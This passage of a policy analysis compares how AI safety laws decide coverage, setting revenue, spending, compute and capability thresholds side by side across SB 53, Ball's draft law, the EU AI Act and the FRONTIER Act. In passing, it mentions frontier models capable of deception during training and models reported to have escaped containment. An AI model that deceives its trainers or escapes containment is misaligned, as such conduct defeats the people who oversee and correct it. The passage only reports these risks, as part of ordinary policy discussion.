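Ball changed the test in a draft federal law that he wrote after leaving the White House. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets the threshold at $1 billion in spending over the preceding 36 months, including spending by affiliates. That averages about $333 million a year. A lab that spent a steady $400 million a year would reach the new threshold after two and a half years but would never reach the annual one.

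The draft no longer counts planned spending. A developer that crosses the threshold after the law takes effect must publish its safety framework within 120 days of the spending first appearing in its audited accounts. A fast-growing lab could therefore operate above the threshold for many months without a published framework.

### Where revenue differs from spending

Spending on AI research measures how much frontier work a company is doing, while revenue measures the commercial success of the whole company. Ball's example is Safe Superintelligence, a lab that planned to release nothing until it had built "superintelligence". In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional post that introduced his draft law, he wrote that the company was spending large sums on research and that the public had an obvious interest in how it handled the risks. A spending test can cover such a company before it sells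 anything, but a revenue test cannot.

The table compares the sample spending test with SB 53 for four invented companies, assuming that each company's figures stay the same from year to year.

| Company | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Largest model (operations) | $1 billion spending test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-funded lab | None | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Basic duties |
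| Carmaker | $10 billion | $200 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Not covered | All duties |
| Established AI company | $5 billion | $4 billion | 10^27 | Covered | All duties |
| Company that combines many small models | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Covered | No duties |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for sparing small companies applies to a revenue test more easily than their other arguments do, and the California committee gave the same reason for adding one. But a revenue test also exempts an investor-funded lab with little revenue, and a company that can spend $2 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety framework.

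The argument about focusing regulators applies only in part. The revenue and compute tests together do produce a short list of companies, but in the table that list includes the carmaker and leaves out a lab that spends ten times as much on frontier research.

Revenue is also a stable measure in one sense, since its meaning does not change when training methods do. But in the state laws, the revenue test only narrows a group that the compute test has already selected, so the laws go out of date if the compute test does. For the same reason, SB 53 would not cover the last company in the table, despite its $5 billion in revenue.

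The argument that firm-based duties help identify risks early does not support revenue thresholds. A developer does its research before it has anything to sell, so a test based on last year's sales may not cover it until it has worked at the frontier for years.

One of their arguments may support a revenue threshold better than a spending threshold. They compare a widely used AI system to a large bank, whose failure can harm the whole economy. A company whose system has hundreds of millions of users will often earn a lot from it, but revenue is an indirect measure of use because many users pay nothing. Ball's draft law counts users directly for one purpose. It would require developers to publish a document explaining how their models are meant to behave if they have at least 25 million monthly users and minors might foreseeably use their products.

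An article in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, makes the bolder claim that SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold puts responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning offers little support for this. They argue that the companies doing the most frontier research need special oversight, but the *Lawfare* claim holds only if those companies are also the ones with high revenue.

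### Triggers and duties are separate choices

A law's trigger and its duties can each concern either the company or the model, which allows four combinations.

| | Duties about each model | Duties about the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Company trigger** | Any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research must test each new model before release | Any such company must vet its staff and protect its training methods |
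| **Model trigger** | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must test it before release | Anyone who has trained such a model must vet their staff and protect their training methods |

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a company trigger with duties that often focus on the company's conduct. Those duties could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They also think a model trigger with company duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

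*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes something close to that intermediate step. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for U.S. securities brokers under government supervision. In the AI version, examiners would audit a developer's practices from data selection to monitoring after release. Membership would depend on having a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and eventually on a capability test.

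Thomas wants startups that develop new models to be members so that their interests are represented, and argues that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with that of frontier compute. Finance-style supervision can therefore work without a size test.

A law can also combine duties tied to the model with duties tied to the firm. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal framework under which the government would both test a developer's models and inspect its safety practices (ARI, 2026).

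SB 53 combines a model trigger with a company trigger. Its basic tier uses a compute test for models, and its upper tier adds a revenue test for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar combination, with spending in place of revenue, as blurring the line between the two approaches.

The reports SB 53 requires on new releases concern individual models, while its whistleblower rules concern the company's conduct. The framework for large developers covers the company's practices, but mostly as they relate to frontier models. The text in AGORA's archive shows how far the law covers the risks in Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples.

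| Risk | How SB 53 treats it for a large developer |
|---|---|
| Theft of a secret training method | Not mentioned; the framework's security section is about unreleased model weights |
| Sabotage by an insider | The framework must address insiders who alter or transfer unreleased weights; other sabotage is not mentioned |
| Quiet removal of an internal safety check | The company must follow its published framework, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
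| Risky internal use of a model | The framework must address it if the model is a frontier model |
| Many small models acting together | Not covered if none of them is a frontier model |
| A frontier model working with a smaller one | Can count as a catastrophic risk if the frontier model materially contributes to the harm |

Ball's draft law would place more requirements on the company's conduct. A developer's framework would have to name the executives responsible, explain who can authorize a training run, and protect other "sensitive artifacts" as well as unreleased weights. Unauthorized access to unreleased weights would count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody.

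Ball returned to the subject in June 2026, after the Trump administration had restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a model. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he argued that developers recover a model's training cost in its first few months of broad release, so delays threaten their business. He proposed that government-certified private auditors check each company against its own safety framework and examine how it controls the use of AI to build more advanced AI.

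Ball was about to join OpenAI, where he was to build a team working on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said the essay reflected his own views, but OpenAI has a direct interest in replacing model-by-model approval.

Commenters on the essay at Hyperdimensional objected that auditing a company against its own rules is circular, since the company can write rules that are easy to meet. One noted that Ball had conceded the point and expected standards to converge with experience. Illinois's audit has a similar weakness, because the auditor checks whether a developer kept its own promises.

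### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to their approach. They think courts and regulators could use existing legal tools to handle the first, that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. They find the second more worrying, that dangerous capabilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. A law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss those models.

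Supporters of this view answer that the leading developers would still need special oversight. The most advanced models could pose new kinds of risk, such as skilled deception during training, and could make familiar risks worse, for example by doing more of the work of building a weapon on their own. This is a good reason to have a law for frontier companies, but it does not reduce the danger from other developers' models.

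Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that danger. A separate company-based law might cover the companies behind the frontier if only a few of them made the risky models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models. They are also open to a cautiously drafted trigger that would cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities.

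The objection is stronger against a revenue test. Like a spending test, a revenue test misses small companies behind the frontier, but it also misses well-funded frontier labs that have not yet earned much. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning, those labs need special oversight even if dangerous capabilities never spread, but SB 53 imposes only the basic duties on them.

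## The view that duties should follow the model's danger

Others focus on the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan could not solve, that of dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. They argue that a law against catastrophic risk should base its duties on the risk a model poses, whoever makes it. On this view, a revenue exemption works against the law's purpose.

### The inconsistency argument

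The argument against SB 53's revenue test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law exists to reduce catastrophic risk.
2. The risk from a model depends on what it can do and how well its developer guards it.
3. Neither of these changes with the developer's revenue.
4. Therefore, by exempting developers with low revenue, the law leaves some models less controlled than others that are no more dangerous.

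In *More on SB 53* (2025), written while the bill was still before the legislature, Neil Chilson, who writes the newsletter Out of Control, argued that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He saw a practical case for the exemption, since compliance is expensive, but thought it came from coalition-building rather than a principle about risk.

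Chilson thought the risks were small and the bill's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of all sizes, so he did not want California to extend the heavier duties to startups. He also objected to revenue thresholds for their effects on growth and competition. His argument about risk is conditional. If legislators believe their own account of the danger, they cannot use it to justify the exemption.

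The third premise is true as a claim about causes, since a company's existing models don't change when its revenue rises from $400 million to $600 million. But a defender of the revenue test needs only the weaker claim that companies with high revenue tend to have the most dangerous models, which is an empirical question.

The second premise is incomplete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that risk also depends on how many malicious people use a model and how well society has prepared. A company with high revenue may have more users, and so more malicious ones. But a lab with little money may guard its model poorly, in which case the exemption removes duties where they are most needed.

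The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because SB 53 also aims to spare small developers. A legislature can give up some of one aim to serve another without contradicting itself.

The same reasoning counts against a compute test, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not safe just because it used fewer than 10^26.

### Supporters with different aims

Governor Newsom used similar reasoning against SB 1047, which had no revenue test. In his 2024 veto message, he warned that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more dangerous. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

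That last complaint concerns how people use a model, not what the model can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wanted stricter rules, rejected it in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that governments that let companies build unsafe systems and then restrict what people do with them will have no way to enforce the restrictions.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does little about the specialized models that worried him. It covers only foundation models, so a model trained just on biological sequences would probably fall outside it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

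Maldonado, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objects that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk and to update the definition regularly. She intends this partly to keep the category small.

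Mowshowitz, Maldonado and Chilson all think danger should be the test, but they differ on how strict a law should be. Mowshowitz wanted strong duties on developers, Maldonado wants exceptional rules for a few models, and Chilson doubted that the duties were worth having.

### From a hazard to a legal duty

A model-risk tier needs a way to turn a feared harm into a test that developers can run. Koessler and her co-authors describe one that begins with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use such limits. In U.S. aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

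The next step is a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. Analysts use it to set the capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and to identify the safety measures that would bring the risk back down. Evaluators then test each AI model against the threshold. If a model exceeds it, the safety measures become duties.

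Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.001 successful biological attacks a year, or one every thousand years. Its analysts estimate that 20 people a year would try to use a given model for such an attack. The added risk is 20 times the increase in each person's chance of success, so the model may raise that chance by at most 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

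Nobody can observe such a small change directly, so evaluators would need to measure a substitute, such as how much better people without biology training plan laboratory work with the model's help. If a model exceeded the threshold, its developer would have to add safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 90 percent of attempts, only two people a year would get help, and the permitted increase would be ten times larger.

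The example also shows how sensitive such a threshold is to the regulator's estimates. If the regulator assumes that 20 people a year would try and the true number is 200, the threshold is ten times too high.

Legislators must also decide whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. Biden's order counted dangerous capabilities even when the developer had added safeguards against their use. This rule makes sense for deciding which models to cover, because users may jailbreak a model or, if its weights are public, try to remove its safeguards. A regulator can then consider the quality of the safeguards when judging whether the developer has met its duties.

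### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Koessler and her co-authors give each kind of threshold a different job.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | Operations used in training | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| **Link to danger** | Weak | Closer, but leaves out who uses the model and how prepared society is | Direct |
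| **Difficulty** | Easy to measure and to forecast before training | Harder; needs evaluations of the model | Hardest; estimates are very unreliable |
| **Recommended use** | First filter, to pick out models for scrutiny | Main trigger for additional safety measures | Guide for setting capability thresholds |

They would not use a compute threshold to decide whether a company may release a model. They would not yet rely on a risk threshold alone either, because risk estimates are too poor. But if a regulator sets capability thresholds without estimating risk, it might unknowingly allow far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because the two thresholds would have no common unit.

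In 2024, three AI companies had published policies with capability thresholds, but no regulator had used one. The three state laws have since required large developers to write their own thresholds.

Training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual for each answer typically lets a model match one trained with about 100 times more compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. This strengthens the case for testing capabilities directly, but evaluators will underestimate a model unless they test it with plenty of compute for each answer.

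### The European Union's model tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts models without measuring the developer's size. It has one set of duties for general-purpose AI models, roughly what U.S. laws call foundation models, and a heavier set for those with "systemic risk".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission also includes some models that don't meet these criteria and excludes some that do, such as a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. Like SB 53, the Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore leave out many of the specialized models that Newsom had in mind.

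The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, gives two routes into the systemic-risk tier:

- The model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations.
- The Commission designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

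The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission's copy marks no changes to this article.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will cross it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties end when it informs the developer of its decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, who stays in the tier if the evidence is unclear.

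The Act lists seven criteria for designations. They include the model's size, training data and compute. They also include evaluations of its capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools, according to a separate set of answers from the European Commission. The developer's revenue is not on the list, though models with many users are often commercially successful. A developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

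All developers in the tier, from startups to large technology companies, have the same list of duties. They must evaluate their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

California and the EU would treat two companies from the previous section's comparison differently. The investor-funded lab has only basic duties in California, but if it offered its model in Europe, the EU would presume that the model belonged in the upper tier. SB 53 does not cover the company that combines many small models, but the EU would presume that the company's largest model, at 8 × 10^25 operations, also belonged in the upper tier.

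But the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they reach the market. A lab that releases nothing could therefore fall outside the EU's upper tier while still being subject to California's basic duties.

### What the EU does for small developers

The EU spares some small developers through its threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it to 10^23 after deciding that several models below that level, trained by academic groups and research nonprofits, were not typical of what the Act should cover. It is also looking for other criteria that smaller developers could check easily.

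Developers of any size can skip some of the Act's documentation if their model is free and open-source, unless it has systemic risk. The Act also promises to support innovation, with a focus on small firms, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to somewhat larger ones, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Such support does not take a model out of the upper tier.

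The EU's fines can be proportionally harsher for small developers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit is whichever amount is higher, so every company with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum. A lab with €10 million in annual turnover could therefore be fined one and a half times its turnover, while it could not be fined under California's SB 53.

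### How far the EU measures danger

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The law's wording fits that description, but the capabilities it refers to are those of the most advanced models at the time. The Commission's guidelines likewise describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

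This makes the tier depend more on whether a model is at the frontier than on whether it is dangerous. Suppose that in 2027 a model can help a non-expert build a biological weapon. By 2030 it may be far less capable than the best models, and its developer could cite this to argue for leaving the tier, even though the model could still help build the weapon. The Commission could answer that the model's impact remained equivalent, but the Act sets no fixed level of dangerous ability above which a model always stays covered.

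Compute also appears to be the main factor in sorting models into tiers so far. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that the Commission was prioritizing review of the compute threshold over the criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November, describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that escaped containment, but mentions no designations.

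### Abilities discovered after training

One objection to capability tests is that they come too late. Developers generally cannot measure what a model can do until they have trained it. By then, someone may have stolen it, or the developer may have caused harm by using it internally, as in the 2026 cyberattacks that came from experiments with unreleased models.

Supporters can reply that a law can use different triggers for different duties. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so a compute threshold could trigger early notice to the regulator and basic security. Duties that depend on what the model can do would apply only after the model is evaluated. This answers the objection, but supporters must then give up the idea that a capability test could trigger every duty.

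*Legal Considerations* also discusses covering models because nobody yet understands them. U.S. law treats chemicals somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and a company needs permission to make anything not on it. A new AI model would be covered until regulators understood its abilities and risks. It would be difficult to decide when they understood it well enough. A well-understood model can also still be dangerous, so a capability test would then have to determine whether it remained covered.

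### Uncertain evaluations

An evaluation can be wrong even after the model has been trained. A model that cannot do a task in testing may be able to do it later with better instructions, more computing power or further training. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. If its test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones, it will flag eight dangerous models and nine harmless ones, and miss two dangerous models. More than half of the flagged models will be harmless.

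How much false alarms matter depends on the duties they trigger. Nine of them are a modest burden if a flagged developer has to publish a safety plan, but a serious one if it cannot release its model. Supporters can therefore accept an imperfect test for light duties and require more evidence for heavy ones, though this position is harder to defend if the test misses most of the dangerous models.

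A company's revenue is much easier to establish, but an accurate revenue figure does not necessarily show whether its models are dangerous. In the same example, a revenue test would identify dangerous models more accurately than the capability test only if high-revenue companies had made most of the 10 dangerous models and few of the harmless ones.

Evaluations also leave room for judgment. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) observes that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that the EU does not require them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes classifying such choices publicly, which would make them visible without dictating them.

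### The incentive not to test

The most awkward objection is that a capability trigger can reward developers for not testing their models. If heavy duties begin when a developer finds that its model can help make a biological weapon, a developer that never checks will not have those duties. A careful company would then face more regulation than a careless one with an equally dangerous model.

Koessler and her co-authors identify a related problem with risk thresholds, which give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A developer can similarly understate a model's capabilities by choosing easy tests, giving the model poor instructions or stopping the tests early. Such avoidance is harder to prove than a missing test.

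A law can remove part of the incentive not to test by covering any model that has a dangerous capability, whether or not its developer knows. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 used the general performance a developer could reasonably expect of a model, so a developer could not have escaped the law just by declining to measure it. Someone still has to discover the capability, however. The EU lets the Commission run its own evaluations, which gives a developer some reason to fear that the capability will be discovered.

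The EU's rules still give developers an incentive not to test general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Developers must document these models but do not have to run the evaluations required in the upper tier. Suppose a company trains an unusually efficient model with 8 × 10^24 operations. If the company tests the model and finds that it matches the most advanced ones, it has produced evidence that the heavier duties apply. Without that test, the Commission or its scientific panel would have to notice the model some other way.

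### Requiring tests above a low compute threshold

An obvious remedy is to require every developer above a low compute threshold to run a standard set of evaluations. Only developers whose models showed dangerous capabilities would take on the heavier duties. Failing to test would itself be a violation, and a developer's revenue would not affect its duties.

The cost depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the tests cost $200,000 per model and computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, the price used earlier for the New York startup.

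| Compute threshold | Cost of compute at the threshold | Tests as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $10 million | 2% |
| 10^24 operations | $1 million | 20% |
| 10^23 operations | $100,000 | 200% |

A developer that could pay for a training run of 10^25 operations could almost certainly pay for the tests too, so a revenue exemption would be hard to justify. At 10^23, the tests would cost twice as much as the compute, and a university lab might give up the project. Some dangerous models would fall below any threshold set high enough for developers to afford the tests. A government could set a lower threshold if it paid for the tests or required only a cheap first screening.

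The remedy works well against developers that would otherwise not test at all, but less well against those that test badly, since a company can run every required evaluation without trying hard to bring out what its model can do. To prevent that, the law would need to require standard methods and an independent check of the results.

European safety groups warned in an open letter, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The European Commission has begun to work out who could do the checking. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have, and its *Call for participants*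 seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

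## The view that size and model tests should be combined

Most legislators have combined tests of the firm and the model. The three state laws and several bills in Congress use a compute test to find models that may be dangerous, and a revenue or spending test to find developers that can afford to comply with heavy duties. How well this works depends on how drafters combine the tests and which duties each one triggers.

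### The legislators' case

Supporters of combining the tests treat compute as evidence about the model and revenue as evidence of whether the developer can pay for lawyers, auditors and safety staff. A law that imposes its heavy duties only on developers that meet both tests will cover a handful of companies, and supporters hope it will meet less opposition as a result.

The July 2025 text of SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, relied on compute alone until the Assembly committee added a revenue test to protect startups. Anthropic defended the revenue test on grounds of risk and cost. In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, first combined a compute test with a spending test, which later amendments replaced with a revenue test.

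Sponsors in Congress have defended size tests more openly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as saying that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". His cosponsor Scott Franklin added that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Massachusetts Democrat who worked with Obernolte, criticizes a California law on training-data summaries because it "does not threshold on size".

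The claim that narrow laws pass more easily is harder to check. SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, but SB 1047's final text also required two conditions, and SB 53's drafters had weakened its audits and penalties as well as its coverage. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act without a revenue test.

The record in Congress is no clearer. *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a June draft that focused on developers of powerful models and did not directly cover most companies that only use AI. Yet *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. A narrow scope may help a bill, but these cases do not isolate its effect.

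### Three ways to join two tests

A drafter can require both tests, accept either one, or arrange duties in steps, with the compute test triggering basic duties and the revenue test adding the rest. The table applies each design to four invented developers that have all trained a foundation model. It uses SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Largest model (operations) | Both tests required | Either test sufficient | Duties in steps |
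|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $5 billion | 10^27 | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| Startup | $80 million | 2 × 10^26 | No duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| Retailer | $20 billion | 10^24 | No duties | All duties | No duties |
| University spin-off | $2 million | 10^24 | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The choice of design doesn't change the outcome for the established company or the spin-off. It does for the startup, which has a powerful model and little revenue, and for the retailer, which has high revenue and a modest model. A law that applies only to companies meeting both tests spares the retailer a pointless burden but doesn't cover the startup. If meeting either test is enough, the law covers the startup, but the retailer must also write safety frameworks for its shopping assistant.

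Some arithmetic shows how large the trade can be. Suppose the compute test flags 80 percent of developers with dangerous models and 20 percent of the others, while the revenue test flags 80 percent and 30 percent. If the two tests err independently, the results are:

| Design | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 80% | 20% |
| Both required | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |
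| Either sufficient | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44% |

Adding a required revenue test removes most of the false alarms but also drops a fifth of the dangerous developers that the compute test caught. However, the two tests are unlikely to be independent, because large training runs cost money. If every developer above the compute threshold also had high revenue, requiring both tests would give the same result as the compute test alone. A required revenue test therefore changes coverage only for developers that exceed the compute threshold but have low revenue, such as the startup.

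SB 53 is a stepped law, but its lower step gives the startup only a few duties, and these carry no civil penalty. In practice, the law is therefore closer to requiring both tests than the table suggests. A drafter could strengthen the lower step without changing either threshold, for example by requiring every frontier developer to publish the results of its risk assessments.

### What California's expert group advised

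Governor Newsom's expert group published its report four weeks before the Assembly committee added the revenue test. The report's chapter on scope distinguishes four kinds of threshold and assesses each.

| Threshold | Example for AI | Parallel in existing law | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Firms with 10 or fewer workers need not keep certain injury records | "Generally undesirable" for now |
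| Cost-level | Compute used in training | Plants need a permit above a set tonnage of air pollution | Should not stand alone; best as a first filter |
| Model-level | Skill at finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain only 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, if experts can agree on which evaluations to trust |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU examines the largest online platforms more closely | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

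Bommasani and colleagues object to developer-level thresholds because they can miss companies that should be covered and include ones that shouldn't. Small organizations can build influential and risky models, and the report gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A threshold based on the whole business, on the other hand, may cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

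They doubt compute for different reasons, because models that handle text, images or video need very different amounts of it, better algorithms make any fixed number obsolete, and compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. They still find it useful for an easy first screening, because developers know a model's compute before they know its abilities or impact.

Bommasani and colleagues reject relying on any single metric. They cite the EU's AI Act as an example of flexibility because it gives regulators the power to designate models below the compute threshold. In the first table, that power would let a regulator move the spin-off into the upper tier if its small model proved unusually dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues also want legislators to provide ways to adjust a metric's value and to replace the metric altogether.

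SB 53 follows this advice in part by using compute as a first filter and adding a second measure. But that measure is revenue, a property of the developer, whereas the report described evaluations and impact as more promising. The legislature must also pass another law to change either metric.

The committee can answer that it wanted to protect startups, and Bommasani and colleagues accept a revenue test for that purpose. The compute filter also addresses much of their concern about companies in other industries, because a firm that has trained a model with 10^26 operations is doing more than experimenting. It does not address their other concern, that small developers can have dangerous models.

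### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The first major federal proposal of 2026, the Great American AI Act, adopted California's revenue figure. Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft in early June. Its upper tier covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

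A post on the forum LessWrong, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, praised the lighter duties for small companies but noted that Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded lab with no product to sell, could also qualify for them. The post added that almost every developer was either in the upper tier or not covered at all, so the lower tier applied to very few.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill adds a third tier and a third test, based on spending.

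| Proposal and tier | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft: smaller frontier developers | Frontier developer below the large tier | Report on each release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; liability for knowingly false statements |
| Great American AI Act draft: large | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Also a published safety framework and outside audits twice a year |
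| FRONTIER Act: all frontier developers | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also a published framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Also over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

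The bill's spending figure for the large tier, and the period it covers, match those in the draft law Dean Ball published the year before. The bill's revenue figure, $50 million over three years, averages under $17 million a year, about one-thirtieth of California's $500 million.

The next table compares the bill with SB 53. It uses the established company and the startup from the earlier table, and the carmaker and the investor-funded lab from the comparison of spending and revenue tests. All four have trained a frontier model, and the startup spends $400 million a year on AI.

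| Company | Revenue in 36 months | AI spending in 36 months | FRONTIER Act tier | SB 53 tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $15 billion | $12 billion | Very large | Large |
| Startup | $240 million | $1.2 billion | Large | Basic |
| Carmaker | $30 billion | $600 million | Basic | Large |
| Investor-funded lab | None | $6 billion | Basic | Basic |

For the startup and the carmaker, the bill reverses California's result by putting the heavier duties on the company that does more AI work. This addresses part of the expert group's objection to measuring the whole business. The investor-funded lab still avoids the heavier duties, despite its spending, because they apply only to companies that also meet the revenue condition.

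The FRONTIER Act's basic tier would be stricter than California's. A frontier developer of any size could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a report 30 days late could cost the startup up to $30 million. The attorney general could also seek a court order to make it comply. The theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody had yet been hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. But developers in the basic tier would not have to assess catastrophic risk, because the assessments required in release reports are those made under a safety framework, which only large developers must have.

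The auditors' tasks also depend on the developer's size. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer's verifier must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier reports at least every six months.

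The bill's most drastic power depends on danger rather than company size. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The startup and the investor-funded lab would be as exposed to such an order as the largest company. However, their dangers would be harder to detect, because only very large developers must have a verifier who reports imminent dangers to the Secretary. For other developers, the government would depend on incident reports, tips and its own inquiries. The Secretary could not use the power against a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

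The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. They are supposed to set each one so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. But better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

This restriction mattered more because the July bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the federal tiers did not cover a dangerous developer, a state could not have covered it with a similar law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but considered it harmful overall because it would displace so much state law.

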